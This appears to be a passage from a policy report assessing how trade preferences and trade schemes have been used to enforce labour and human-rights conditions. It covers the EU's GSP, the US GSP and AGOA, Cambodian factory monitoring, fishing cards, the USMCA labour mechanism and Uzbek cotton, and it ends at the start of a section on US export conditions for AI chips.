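The EU has granted GSP preferences since 1971 and has withdrawn them over labour or human rights four times. The scheme had 177 beneficiaries before a 2014 reform and 88 after it, according to *The Commission proposal on reforming the Generalised Scheme of Tariff Preferences* (Van der Loo, 2022), a study for the European Parliament. It now has 65. Counting only 65 countries a year since 1995 still gives about 2,000 country-years, or one withdrawal for every 500.

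Most of those country-years involved no breach grave enough for withdrawal, so the withdrawal rate among serious violators matters more. Nobody keeps an official list of serious violators. By early 2022, the European Parliament had urged the Commission 11 times to consider withdrawing a country's preferences, according to Van der Loo. In 2023 Human Rights Watch named eight countries that were still benefiting despite serious violations: Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan under GSP+, and Bangladesh, Cambodia and Myanmar under EBA. Only Cambodia was under any penalty at the time.

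Labour violations are even more common. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report worker-rights scores for 106 beneficiaries of the US scheme in 2011. Of these, 35 had severe violations and 66 had moderate ones, so suspending every violator would have left five beneficiaries.

In *A Little Less Conversation* (2015), Vogt argued that many governments responsible for serious labour violations kept their EU trade preferences, even under GSP+, which is meant for countries with exemplary records. He blamed the Commission for wanting to avoid enforcement long after dialogue had failed and for misunderstanding how the ILO supervises its conventions.

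### Which violators lose their preferences

Orbie and Tortell, in *The New GSP+ Beneficiaries*, ranked countries by how strongly the ILO had condemned them. They found that EU sanctions followed the ranking, but admissions to GSP+ followed it much less closely. They point to path dependence, in which earlier decisions shape later ones.

According to Portela and Orbie's *Sanctions under the EU's Generalised System of Preferences (GSP)*, the EU had imposed foreign policy sanctions on Myanmar and Belarus before it withdrew their trade preferences. The ILO had also set up a commission of inquiry, its most serious form of investigation, for each country. Sri Lanka lost its preferences without being under such sanctions. Portela and Orbie attribute this exception to the EU having separate institutions for trade preferences and foreign policy.

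Myanmar met both conditions again after the 2021 coup. The EU imposed several rounds of sanctions on people and companies linked to the army. An ILO commission of inquiry reported in October 2023 on forced labour and the suppression of unions. In June 2025 the ILO invoked Article 33 of its constitution, which allows it to recommend action against a country that ignores such a commission. Yet Myanmar still has its EBA preferences, and the EU imported €2.96 billion of goods under them in 2024.

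In 1997 the EU withdrew preferences from the same country over one of the same abuses. At the time, the preferences covered less than 1 per cent of the country's exports. The most obvious difference between the two decisions is the size of the trade. Another is the humanitarian crisis, which the Commission gives as its main reason for leaving the preferences in place.

### Harm to workers and losses to importers

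The European Commission prefers sanctions on the people responsible for Myanmar's coup to a suspension of trade preferences, arguing that the response should "do no harm" to civilians. It says that more than 16 million people in the country urgently need aid, and that garment factories employ many women and internal migrants who might otherwise have no formal work. If all of Myanmar's preferential exports were clothing, a suspension would add the normal 12 per cent duty, or about €355 million a year, to their cost. European buyers could avoid the duty by ordering from Bangladesh.

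Withdrawing preferences also conflicts with the scheme's purpose of reducing poverty. *GSP and GSP Conditionality under the Trump Administration* (2020), a post on a trade-law blog, rejects policy conditions on preferences, whatever their goal, because they can undermine the development benefits. Van der Loo cites Portela's argument that withdrawal "hits the wrong targets" and may even worsen the rights situation. Portela's example is the damage to Myanmar's textile industry, but Cambodia is a better one because the first EU withdrawal, from Myanmar, affected very little trade.

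Not all the workers who would bear the losses agree that the EU should spare them. After the coup, several of Myanmar's union federations called for comprehensive economic sanctions, arguing that the army was a greater danger to workers than sanctions were. Union leaders cannot speak for every worker who depends on a factory wage, but the Commission's argument is weaker if organised workers reject it.

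A suspension would also hurt European importers, which is why clothing retailers lobbied to keep Myanmar's preferences after 2017. Harm to workers and harm to importers both grow with the volume of trade, so the pattern of withdrawals can't show which matters more to the Commission.

In its decisions on farm goods, the Commission evidently accepts some harm to producers in poor countries when European producers gain from it. In 2024 it re-imposed safeguard measures, which protect EU producers from a surge in imports, on rice from Cambodia and Myanmar. Myanmar's rice growers are hardly better able to absorb a loss than its garment workers. In June 2025 the Commission suspended Pakistan's preferences for non-fuel ethanol for two years, citing a serious disturbance in the EU market.

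### Pakistan under GSP+

Pakistan is the most direct test of the EU's willingness to suspend trade preferences. It is the largest exporter under GSP+ and sells 28 per cent of its exports to the EU.

The Commission's 2026 assessment describes failures much more serious than slow reform. A national commission on enforced disappearances has closed more than 9,000 cases without finding evidence of state involvement in any, and nobody has ever been prosecuted for a disappearance. An estimated 3 million people were living in debt bondage in 2023. Fewer than 600 labour inspectors cover a workforce of about 70 million. A criminal network entrapped more than 800 people, mostly young men, in false blasphemy cases, and over 300 of them were still in jail in April 2026.

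Pakistan does respond to monitoring, however. EU officials visited in November and December 2025. That November, the government approved rules to implement its torture law, and Balochistan outlawed child marriage. Parliament approved a commission for minorities at the end of the year. The timing suggests the threat has some effect on legislation. But parliament also amended the constitution in November, and the European Commission reports concerns that recent amendments have weakened the courts and military accountability. Pakistan's rulers appear willing to pass laws to keep GSP+, but not to give up control over the security forces.

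The Commission lists priorities for "future engagement" and has not opened a withdrawal case. As the assessment notes, Pakistan meets most of its reporting duties and cooperates with the monitors, which makes continued dialogue easier to defend.

### Foreign policy and rival powers

European governments have reasons to stay on good terms with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, borders Afghanistan and fought a brief conflict with India in May 2025, though the Commission does not say that these reasons affected its judgement. The influence of strategic interests is clearer in the American case. Hafner-Burton and colleagues recount that the US removed many of Pakistan's main exports from its scheme after the nuclear tests of the 1990s, then restored them when it needed Pakistan as an ally against terrorism.

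The Philippines kept GSP+ even at the height of its "war on drugs", in which police and gunmen killed thousands of people. Human Rights Watch says the EU supported a UN investigation and froze talks on a free trade agreement, but did not threaten to suspend GSP+. In July 2023, the Commission's president announced in Manila that the trade talks would resume. The EU may have considered the frozen talks a sufficient penalty, but it lifted it after what Human Rights Watch calls limited progress.

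Fear of losing influence to a rival is harder to document. The Commission says that keeping Myanmar in EBA preserves leverage and that factories supplying the EU have better labour standards than their competitors, which implies that other buyers would demand lower standards. In 2024, China sold Pakistan €14.7 billion of goods, against the EU's €2.7 billion. But buying machinery from China does not give Pakistan a customer for its bed linen, and it would struggle to find another market for what it sells in Europe. China can offer loans and political support, but these matter more to a government than to its exporters.

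### Enhanced engagement and Bangladesh

The Commission's main alternative to withdrawal in EBA countries is "enhanced engagement", which it began in 2017 with Bangladesh, Cambodia and Myanmar. Officials raise specific failings with the government, ask for concrete action, review progress and send missions. If this fails, the Commission can open a formal withdrawal case. Only these three countries have gone through enhanced engagement, but they supplied 86.5 per cent of EBA imports between 2022 and 2024.

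The EU's engagement has worked differently in Cambodia and Myanmar. In Cambodia, it led to the partial withdrawal of trade preferences in 2020 and continued afterwards. A royal pardon in May 2026 ended opposition leader Kem Sokha's house arrest, but restrictions on his political activity and foreign travel remain. In Myanmar, the EU has had no formal contact with the military regime since the coup and talks instead to companies, civil society and democratic groups. These talks may help the EU judge the effects of trade, but the EU can't use them to persuade a government that takes no part in them.

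Bangladesh has the best results. Since July 2021, it has been carrying out a National Action Plan to reform its labour laws and publishing progress reports, according to the EEAS. Most of the important steps came after August 2024, when mass protests brought down a government that had ruled for 15 years. Muhammad Yunus's interim administration ratified three ILO conventions in 2025, two on workplace safety and one on violence and harassment. It also amended the labour act to ease union registration, allow bargaining at a higher level and give inspectors more powers. A newly elected parliament adopted these changes, with further amendments, in April 2026.

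The effect on working life is uncertain. ILO experts have not yet assessed the latest amendments, and the Commission still reports that unions face serious restrictions and many children do hazardous work. In March 2026 the ILO postponed until March 2027 a decision on a long-running complaint against Bangladesh.

Pressures besides the EU's could explain the reforms. The ILO complaint came with its own roadmap, and Bangladesh may soon have to apply for GSP+. The change of government probably mattered most, as it had in Sri Lanka in 2015. Still, after seven years of engagement, the new ministers had a detailed list of what the EU wanted. The process did less to restrain the old government. According to the UN human rights office, that government's forces carried out large-scale unlawful killings during the 2024 protests.

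### Vague benchmarks and a blunt penalty

The regulation does not specify how many jailed unionists or disappeared activists make a violation "serious and systematic". Van der Loo reports criticism of these unclear thresholds and of the limited openness about the "scorecards", the lists of concerns that the EU discusses with GSP+ governments. Vagueness makes the threat less believable, but it also suits the Commission, which would have to either act or back down in public if it published a deadline and a country missed it.

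Outside GSP+, the Commission may also lack the evidence to act. Standard GSP and EBA have no detailed monitoring procedure, and the ILO's expert committee examines only conventions that a country has ratified. The Commission proposed extending the grounds for withdrawing preferences to all 32 conventions. According to its impact assessment, the extra work could stay small if the Commission did no systematic monitoring and withdrew preferences only for "particularly blatant violations".

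Critics also call withdrawal a blunt instrument. It can be partial, as it was for Sri Lanka and Cambodia, and in Cambodia's case the Commission considered the likely effects on workers when it chose the products. But a tariff applies to every exporter of a product, including those that treat their workers well, and a tariff on garments won't punish a general responsible for a massacre if he owns no garment factory. Van der Loo notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal gave it no power to withdraw preferences from particular companies.

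### What American decisions track

Hafner-Burton and colleagues used data on 150 countries from 1986 to 2012 to test whether the US punishes abuses or protects its own industries. They compared decisions to review or suspend a country with its worker-rights score, its exports that compete with vulnerable US industries, and how far its UN votes differed from US votes.

Countries with worse labour records were more likely to face action. A country one standard deviation worse than average on worker rights was about twice as likely to be under review as a country one standard deviation better than average, and more than four times as likely to lose its preferential trade status. Exporting goods that competed with American ones made a review more likely but had no detectable effect on suspension. Among countries that violated worker rights, the US was no harsher on those that competed with American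 firms.

The rights scores come from State Department reports, so part of this result could reflect officials writing harshly about unfriendly governments. But the result held with other measures of labour rights, repression and democracy. The US Department of Labor similarly concluded that fears of protectionist misuse had "not been borne out by experience". No company had ever filed a petition over a country's labour practices.

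Foreign policy did affect suspension decisions. Governments whose UN votes differed more from those of the United States were more likely to be suspended. *Politicized Trade* similarly finds that allies are investigated as often as other countries but punished less.

US law allows the government to end a country's preference for a product once its exports of that product pass a set value or half of all American imports of it. Between 2002 and 2009, these limits excluded goods worth about $6.5 billion a year, while suspensions over worker rights excluded $216 million, less than 1 per cent of the value of trade under the scheme. Competition with American industry predicted the product limits. Countries with worse labour records lost their preference on fewer products, probably because the strongest exporters tend to be richer and treat workers better.

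The US enforces its labour conditions sincerely but with limited effort. Only about 5 per cent of beneficiaries were under review at any time, and fewer than 1 per cent were fully suspended. American officials are much more willing to withdraw preferences when doing so benefits a domestic producer, as the European Commission was with rice and ethanol.

### Why AGOA removals are more common

The US has been much more willing to remove countries from AGOA. It removed eight between January 2022 and January 2024, twice the EU's total since 1997. Ethiopia, Guinea and Mali lost their status in 2022, Burkina Faso in 2023, and the Central African Republic, Gabon, Niger and Uganda in 2024. Five of the eight had had military coups. The others lost access mainly over human-rights abuses, including abuses during Ethiopia's war in Tigray and in Uganda after it passed a harsh law against homosexuality.

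AGOA's rules make removal easier. The annual review requires the US to make a decision even if it keeps a violator, and a coup is easier to prove than a systematic violation of labour rights. The US also usually loses little by removing a country, since most of the eight sold it very little under the scheme. South Africa, by far the largest exporter, stayed in the scheme in 2023 and 2024 even though members of Congress complained about its ties with Russia.

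Removing a country from AGOA rarely fixed the problem that had led to its removal. A year later, military leaders still ruled all five countries removed after coups. Uganda kept the law that had led to its removal. Ethiopia signed a peace agreement ten months after losing access, but the course of the war and African Union mediation explain that better than tariffs do. The US had still not readmitted Ethiopia when AGOA lapsed in 2025, which gives other governments little reason to expect a quick reward for reform.

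Suspending trade preferences can hurt workers. Madagascar lost its AGOA trade preferences in 2010 after a coup. Its clothing exports to the United States fell by well over half, and many thousands of garment workers lost their jobs. The US restored the preferences in 2014, after elections. By then, Madagascar had also faced four years of suspended aid and regional pressure.

Eswatini had a clearer way to regain access after losing it in 2015 over restrictions on unions and protest. The US set five benchmarks, most of them changes to specific laws. The government met them and regained access in 2018. But the new laws did not make the monarchy tolerate opposition. In 2021, its security forces shot dozens of people dead during pro-democracy protests.

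The most effective recent threat under AGOA served an American business interest. In the used-clothing dispute that began in 2017, the threat of losing AGOA benefits led Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda to back away from planned restrictions on imports. Rwanda did not, and in 2018 it lost duty-free access for clothing. Those three governments had to abandon a tariff policy, which was much easier than giving up political control.

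### Hidden success or empty threat

The Commission argues that suspensions are the wrong measure. It calls GSP+ dialogue "a driver for improvement over time" and says that a country outside the scheme has less reason to listen. Some evidence supports this. Van der Loo reports that GSP+ members do better than others at reporting under human-rights and labour conventions, and that monitoring has led to better-informed talks.

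But the scheme's 2018 mid-term evaluation concluded that the possibility of withdrawal did not effectively deter violations. A later study for the Commission found that some countries lacked the capacity to comply, and that the possible loss of preferences was not enough to change other countries' plans. If suspensions were rare because the threat worked, these evaluations should have found more governments refraining from violations.

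Human Rights Watch accepts that pressure can work. It credits the EU and the European Parliament with helping to secure bail for leading rights defenders in Bangladesh, and says the EU has made clear to Sri Lanka that it expects concrete progress. But it objects that the Commission decides whether abuses occurred, whether they are serious enough and whether to act, all without public benchmarks.

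The cases differ enough that a single verdict would be misleading.

| Country | What happened while it kept its preferences | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, labour law | A public reform plan, with major changes after the 2024 change of government | Partial success, helped by other pressures |
| Bangladesh, political rights | Disappearances, then mass killings in 2024 | Empty threat |
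| Pakistan | New laws around monitoring visits, but more disappearances | Some success on legislation, empty on the security forces |
| Philippines | Thousands of killings in the drug war | Empty threat |
| Sri Lanka since 2017 | Repeated EU demands to repeal its anti-terrorism law; replacement bills of 2018 and 2023 never passed, and a new draft followed in December 2025 | Weak threat |
| Kyrgyzstan | New restrictions on media and civil society; closure of its torture-prevention centre in 2025 | Empty threat |
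| Myanmar since 2021 | EU sanctions on the army, but no talks with it about EBA | No threat in practice |

Hidden success is most plausible where the EU kept making the same demand and a government could meet it by passing a law or adopting a plan. It is least plausible where security forces were killing or detaining critics, because the abuse continued in public and the EU did not withdraw preferences. Sri Lanka falls between the two. The EU's demand was specific and public, but governments there have kept using the anti-terrorism law for more than eight years since the country regained GSP+, with no penalty for the delay.

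## Trade schemes that changed practice

Trade pressure has sometimes changed what employers and officials do, as well as what the law requires. Observers report such changes in Cambodian garment factories, in fishing fleets whose governments the EU had warned, in individual Mexican factories and in Uzbekistan's cotton fields. None of these cases relied mainly on a threat to withdraw a whole country's tariff preferences.

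### Cambodia: a bonus to earn every year

Until 2005, rich countries used quotas to limit clothing imports from most large suppliers. Cambodia entered the industry too late to have a quota. Its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998, and American textile companies asked for limits. In January 1999, the American and Cambodian governments agreed on quotas for the twelve largest categories of clothing and a way for Cambodia to earn larger quotas.

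Under the textile pact between the US and Cambodia, basic quotas rose automatically by 6 per cent a year, according to The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*. The US could add a bonus if the factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international labour rights. The maximum bonus was 14 per cent at first and later 18 per cent. Factory owners had hoped for 30 per cent. Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, records actual bonuses of 9 per cent for each of 2000, 2001 and 2002, 12 per cent for 2003 and 18 per cent for 2004. She values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million in exports.

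The two governments met twice a year to set goals for the next six to twelve months, such as issuing a missing regulation or fixing a serious problem at a particular factory. The US then granted the bonus for the following year only, so Cambodia in effect had to meet a new entry condition every year. Because the basic quotas kept growing, the US could withhold a bonus with little disruption to existing trade.

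The US needed evidence from inside the factories, and Cambodia's own inspectors could not supply it. Civil servants earned about $28 a month on average, less than the garment industry's $45 minimum wage, and inspectors often took bribes. The governments turned to the ILO, which had never inspected private workplaces before. It hired eight Cambodian monitors, paid them well by local standards, and had them check each factory against a list of 156 items. The ILO first published the results for a group of factories without naming them and gave the owners several months to fix the problems. The monitors then returned, and the next report named each factory and listed which problems it had and had not fixed. The programme cost less than $4 per worker a year.

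At first, factories could refuse inspection and still share in the national bonus, while those that took part paid for the improvements. In March 2001 the Cambodian government closed this loophole by reserving US export quota for factories in the programme, so every exporter that needed quota had to let the monitors in.

By mid-2004 the ILO had reported on second visits to 121 factories.

| Issue | Nothing to correct | Corrected everything | Corrected some problems | Corrected nothing |
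|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom of association | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Almost every factory made some progress on pay and safety, but about a third did nothing about excessive hours, and a quarter did nothing about violations of union rights. Some of the good results had little to do with the scheme. For example, the monitors found hardly any child labour on their first visits, so there was little to correct.

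Polaski represented the US in the 2001 talks and judges the scheme a success. Her evidence that better conditions attracted buyers is mixed. Between 1999 and 2002, Cambodia's exports to the US of clothing under quota grew by 45 per cent, while its exports of other clothing grew by 302 per cent. She attributes the faster growth to buyers who cared about labour standards, but exporters would also have shifted towards unrestricted products because quotas held back the rest. Nike's return to Cambodia is stronger evidence. It had left after a BBC programme alleged child labour at a supplier, and came back once the ILO had published its first report. The US bonuses for 2000 and 2001 are weaker evidence of a link to factory conditions, because officials decided them before they had any ILO findings.

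The worldwide quota system ended on 1 January 2005, and the American quota bonus ended with it. Carnegie Endowment's *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World* (2005) confirms that inspection continued. The government and manufacturers had asked the ILO in 2003 to stay because they had concluded that good labour standards would still attract buyers without the quotas. Buyers later surveyed for the World Bank said they would keep ordering if credible monitoring continued. The programme, renamed Better Factories Cambodia, stopped naming individual factories in its public reports after 2006 and resumed only in 2014. Inspection gave workers little protection when they confronted the state, and in January 2014 security forces shot dead at least four people during a garment workers' strike over pay.

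### The EU's warnings on illegal fishing

Since 2010 the EU has been able to ban fish from countries that do not control illegal fishing. According to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*, the Commission first issues a warning, known as a yellow card, and discusses the problems with the government. If the country doesn't do enough, it gets a red card, and the EU bans fish caught by its vessels. The EU lifts the card once the country fixes the problems. FishWise's *Illegal Chinese Fishing Vessel Captured in International Enforcement Effort* reports that countries have six months after a warning to show improvement, though the EU often allows much longer.

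The EU opened 25 of these procedures between 2012 and about mid-2019, according to EUbusiness. Six led to a ban, and by then the EU had lifted three, leaving bans on Cambodia, Comoros and St Vincent and the Grenadines. It banned Cameroon and Trinidad and Tobago in 2023, bringing the total to at least eight bans, compared with four withdrawals of tariff preferences over labour or human rights.

The EU probably acts more readily on illegal fishing because European fishing crews compete with illegal catches and benefit when these disappear from the market. A ban also covers a single industry, so it puts less of the overall trade relationship at risk.

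Thailand is the best-known success. It was selling the EU more than half a billion euros' worth of fish a year when the Commission warned it over illegal fishing in April 2015. The military government, which could legislate by decree, issued a new fisheries law that year with much higher fines. The government also required tracking devices on larger boats and opened centres to inspect boats as they left and entered port. The Commission lifted the warning in January 2019, as EUbusiness' *EU lifts Thailand's 'yellow card' for illegal fishing* (2019) reports. Taiwan, warned in October 2015, spent three and a half years rewriting its fisheries law and improving controls and traceability before its warning was lifted, according to EU Reporter's *EU lifts Taiwan's yellow card following reforms* (2019).

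Thai reform went further on fishing than on the treatment of crews. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2018 that forced labour was still widespread on Thai boats. Some of the fishing rules may not last. In December 2024, with an elected government back in office, Thailand's House of Representatives voted for amendments that would reduce penalties and again allow boats to transfer their catch at sea, which makes illegal fish harder to trace. Other countries have already relapsed in the Commission's judgement. It lifted its warnings to Panama and Ghana, then warned Panama again in 2019 and Ghana again in 2021.

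Here too, critics have accused the EU of leniency towards important trading partners. When the Commission lifted South Korea's warning in April 2015, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament said in *Illegal fishing* (2015) that trade policy had prevailed over continuing concerns. Shipowners can also avoid a reformed country's rules by registering their boats elsewhere. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The European Union Can Curb Illegal Fishing by Closing Vessel Registration Loopholes* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Oceana, which found that EU citizens and companies own at least 105 large vessels at high risk of illegal fishing. Some fly the flags of countries under an EU warning. A country can therefore clean up its own fleet without much reducing total illegal fishing.

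The EU asked Sri Lanka for an easy change and a hard one at the same time: fixing its fisheries control and replacing its anti-terrorism law. The EU banned Sri Lankan fish in early 2015 and lifted the ban in April 2016, according to EUbusiness' *EU issues country warnings against illegal fishing* (2016). The Sirisena government fixed fisheries control in little more than a year but never replaced the anti-terrorism law.

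### Mexico: penalties for single factories

In the USMCA, the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, the United States and Mexico created the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, a procedure for individual workplaces that covers only the rights to form unions and bargain collectively. It was partly a reaction to a failed complaint against Guatemala. In 2008, unions complained under an earlier trade agreement that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. Nine years later, a panel rejected the claim because the lack of enforcement had not affected trade in the way the agreement required.

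The new mechanism has short deadlines, which Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) sets out:

1. Anyone can petition the US government, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible.
2. The US asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish.
3. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments consult for 10 days on a remedy.
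4. If they can't agree, the US can ask for a panel of experts. If the panel finds a violation, the US can suspend the factory's tariff preference or penalise its goods. It can refuse entry to the goods of repeat offenders.

Pressure on the factory usually begins at the second step, when the US suspends "liquidation", the final calculation of duty on the factory's goods. The goods can still enter the country, as IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) explains. But importers don't know how much duty they will owe, which gives them a reason to press the factory to settle.

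The US brought two cases in 2021, four in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counts another 20 between January 2025 and 28 October 2026. That makes about 50, roughly half of which concern the car industry.

Many cases end quickly. Impro Industries, a parts maker, settled 54 days after the American request in 2024, while the case at Draxton, another parts maker, took 314 days, according to dates in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases*. Cases that Mexico or the company contests can take far longer. Workers at the Camino Rojo gold mine complained in June 2024, and the panel ruled in their favour in March 2026. Maquila Solidarity Network reports that Mexico's government disputed the ruling. The mine's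 Canadian owner still agreed to replace the general manager and give the independent union access, but the remedy included no strong commitment to protect union supporters who had received death threats and were in hiding.

By August 2025, 32 USMCA labour cases had ended, and in 11 of them workers gained a new union or a new or revised collective agreement. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) finds that nearly two thirds of concluded cases led companies to reinstate workers they had fired for union activity. At General Motors' plant in Silao, 6,500 workers voted out a contract negotiated by an entrenched union, formed an independent one and won an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

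Results have weakened over time. Most cases opened since 2023 have not produced a new union or contract. Half of those concluded by mid-2025 closed during Mexico's own review, and it is unclear whether a case closed this way counts as a first violation if the company offends again. At the call-centre company Atento, a panel found that neutrality statements and training had not brought lasting change. VU Manufacturas closed its factory after two cases, although it had been facing bankruptcy before the first petition.

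By July 2025, American officials had counted nearly 45,000 workers who had benefited and more than $6 million in back pay, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker for importers. Those workers are equivalent to less than 1 per cent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce of more than 5 million. Other employers may have behaved better to avoid a case. At a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, an independent union organised successfully without a case being brought. Brookings finds no sign of such an effect in wages across the wider economy.

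The mechanism also enforces reforms that Mexico had already made. Unions had complained to the ILO in 2009, and the US raised the issue in trade talks in 2015 and 2016. Mexico changed its constitution in 2017. In 2019, under President López Obrador, it gave workers a secret vote on their contracts and created new labour courts. American pressure and a long domestic campaign for independent unions both influenced these reforms.

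The US threat to enforce union rights in Mexico is more believable because enforcement also serves US commercial interests. Higher Mexican wages reduce the incentive to move American jobs there. In announcing a case against Yokohama Tire's Mexican plant in September 2026, the US trade representative mentioned that the company had recently closed a plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 people. *From Linkages to Disconnects* (2026) describes the mechanism as a tool for moving production away from low-cost countries as well as for enforcing rights.

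Support for the mechanism has become less secure. In July 2026 the US declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, so the agreement now faces annual reviews. Both governments have also cut money for institutions that support labour reform. In Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), unions say the mechanism has contributed to dozens of victories, but complain of flawed investigations and long waits for panel decisions.

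### Uzbekistan: the end of forced cotton picking

For decades, Uzbek officials sent students, teachers, nurses and other citizens to pick cotton under state quotas. More than a million children and adults were being forced to work when a coalition of rights groups and unions began its campaign in 2007, according to Cotton Campaign's *Consolidating Reforms to End Forced Labor and Promoting Responsible Sourcing From Uzbekistan*. Clothing brands responded with a boycott, and 331 eventually pledged not to knowingly use Uzbek cotton.

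The ILO began monitoring Uzbekistan's cotton harvest in 2015 under an agreement with the World Bank. After the 2017 harvest, ILO (2018) reported that systematic child labour had ended and that the government was taking concrete steps against forced labour. Uzbekistan abolished state cotton quotas in 2020. By then, private companies called clusters, which grow and process cotton and often make textiles, were taking over the crop. Global Voices' *Is this the end of forced labor for Uzbekistan's cotton industry?* (2024) counts 142 clusters.

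The ILO found the 2021 harvest free of systematic forced labour and child labour. Eurasianet's *Uzbekistan* reports that the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights, an independent group based in Berlin, found no government-imposed forced labour for the first time in 11 years of monitoring. The campaign lifted its boycott in March 2022.

GSP+ can explain only a small part of this. Uzbekistan joined in April 2021, more than three years after the ILO reported the end of systematic child labour and a year after the government abolished the quotas. The hope of joining may have encouraged earlier reforms, and membership may have helped with the last stage. Ratification clearly did not cause the change, because Uzbekistan had ratified the ILO convention on abolishing forced labour in 1997, according to GSP Hub's *GSP convention compliance database on Uzbekistan*, and went on forcing people to pick cotton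 for another two decades. During that time it had standard GSP, and the EU never opened a withdrawal case.

Earlier, in 2011, the European Parliament refused to approve a textile trade agreement with Uzbekistan because of child labour, and it withheld consent until December 2016. The authorities began keeping younger children out of the cotton fields in 2012, under President Islam Karimov. But they replaced them by mobilising more adults and older students, so the pressure at first changed who picked the cotton more than it reduced coercion.

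The boycott probably influenced Uzbekistan more than GSP+ did, because it threatened sales and not only a tariff saving. It also became more costly as Uzbekistan tried to move from exporting raw cotton to exporting yarn and clothing, which it hoped to sell to the boycotting brands. Ecotextile News' *Uzbekistan making progress on forced labour* reports that the country hoped its reforms would end the boycotts. The two incentives reinforced each other, because lower duties under GSP+ are worth little to a clothing factory that major brands refuse to buy from.

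Even so, years of boycott did not lead Karimov to dismantle the system. The decisive reforms came after he died in 2016 and Shavkat Mirziyoyev, who wanted to open the economy, took over. Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan Ends Systemic Forced Labor, Civil Society Says* (2022) credits both the activists who documented the abuse and the new government's "bold steps". Most likely, the change of leadership made reform possible, and the boycott gave the new leaders a commercial reason to carry it through and to let outsiders verify it.

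The gains could still be lost. The government retains some control over the harvest, and many independent monitoring groups cannot work freely because they cannot register. If officials returned to coercion, fewer people could report it.

### Comparing the designs

The cases differ in how much the supplier asked for at once, who checked the results and who would have paid for a refusal.

| Feature | Cambodia | Fishing cards | Mexico | Uzbekistan |
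|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of step | A year's progress for a year's bonus | A working national system of fisheries control | Remedies at one workplace | Ending a national labour system |
| Inspection | ILO, in every factory using the quotas | EU officials | Mexico's labour ministry, then sometimes a panel | ILO and the Uzbek Forum |
| Speed | Decision every year | Nearly four years for Thailand and Taiwan | Two months to two years or more | 15 years from the start of the campaign, about five under the new president |
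| Target | The state, but uninspected factories got no quota | The state | The firm | The state, through its cotton sales |
| Later record | Inspection outlived the bonus | Second warnings for Ghana and Panama | Some remedies did not last | No return to the old system by 2022, but weak independent monitoring |

Most of these cases involved specific demands and a clear reward for meeting them. A Cambodian factory knew which of the 156 items it had failed. A Mexican company gets its normal customs treatment back once it has carried out the agreed plan, and the EU lifts a fishing card when it accepts a country's reforms. Belarus also had a clear list of demands in its GSP case but could not be sure that meeting them would restore its preferences.

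Private buyers mattered in three of the four cases. They shared the supplier government's aim for their own reasons. Nike and the cotton brands were protecting their reputations, and importers of Mexican car parts wanted predictable duties. These motives also help explain why inspections in Cambodia continued after the quotas ended.

Independent inspection was strongest in Cambodia and Uzbekistan, which also have the most convincing evidence of changed conduct. This is partly because nobody could have documented the change without inspectors. But inspection also affected behaviour directly in Cambodia, where buyers used the ILO's reports to decide which factories to order from. In Mexico the labour ministry investigates first, and in January 2026 it found no violation at Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker. The two governments still agreed that October on a plan under which 12 dismissed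 workers would get their jobs back or receive severance.

Narrowly targeted measures brought faster results than broad ones, but they also changed less. Penalising one Mexican factory spares workers at the others, unlike a national tariff, but it leaves conditions unchanged at the thousands of workplaces where nobody has filed a petition. After 2001, Cambodia's scheme avoided much of this trade-off because the whole country could earn the bonus, but a factory that refused inspection could not use it.

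The demands were easier to meet than those the EU made of Belarus or of Cambodia in 2019. Paying overtime correctly, tracking fishing boats or reinstating a few dozen workers does not threaten a government's hold on power. Ending forced cotton picking in Uzbekistan was a much larger change, but it suited a new president who wanted foreign buyers and investment. Independent organising still remained difficult in three of the four cases. A quarter of the re-inspected Cambodian factories corrected nothing on union rights, entrenched unions still control most unionised workplaces in Mexico, and Uzbekistan ended forced picking without allowing independent groups to register freely.

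## Conditions attached to AI chips and models so far

The United States has imposed almost all the conditions that governments have attached to AI chips and models so far. Most are meant to prevent diversion, above all to China, or to secure data centres and models against theft. Several bring the United States money, through a share of sales or a promise to invest there, while safety obligations are much rarer.

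### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the broadest scheme yet, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Companies already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China and some other countries. The rule would have extended that requirement to the whole world, then eased it according to where the buyer had its headquarters and how many chips it wanted. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, likens the three resulting groups of countries to first class, coach and no ticket.

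The table gives the limits as numbers of advanced chips of the time, using figures from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Buyer | What it could get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in one of 18 close allies | Unlimited chips within those countries | Certify that it would not pass them on to excluded users |
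| Approved company from an ally, building elsewhere | Up to 7% of its computing power in any one country | Security standards |
| Approved company from another eligible country | About 320,000 chips by 2027 | Security standards |
| Small buyer outside the allies | About 1,700 chips a year | Certify its total; the seller notifies the Bureau |
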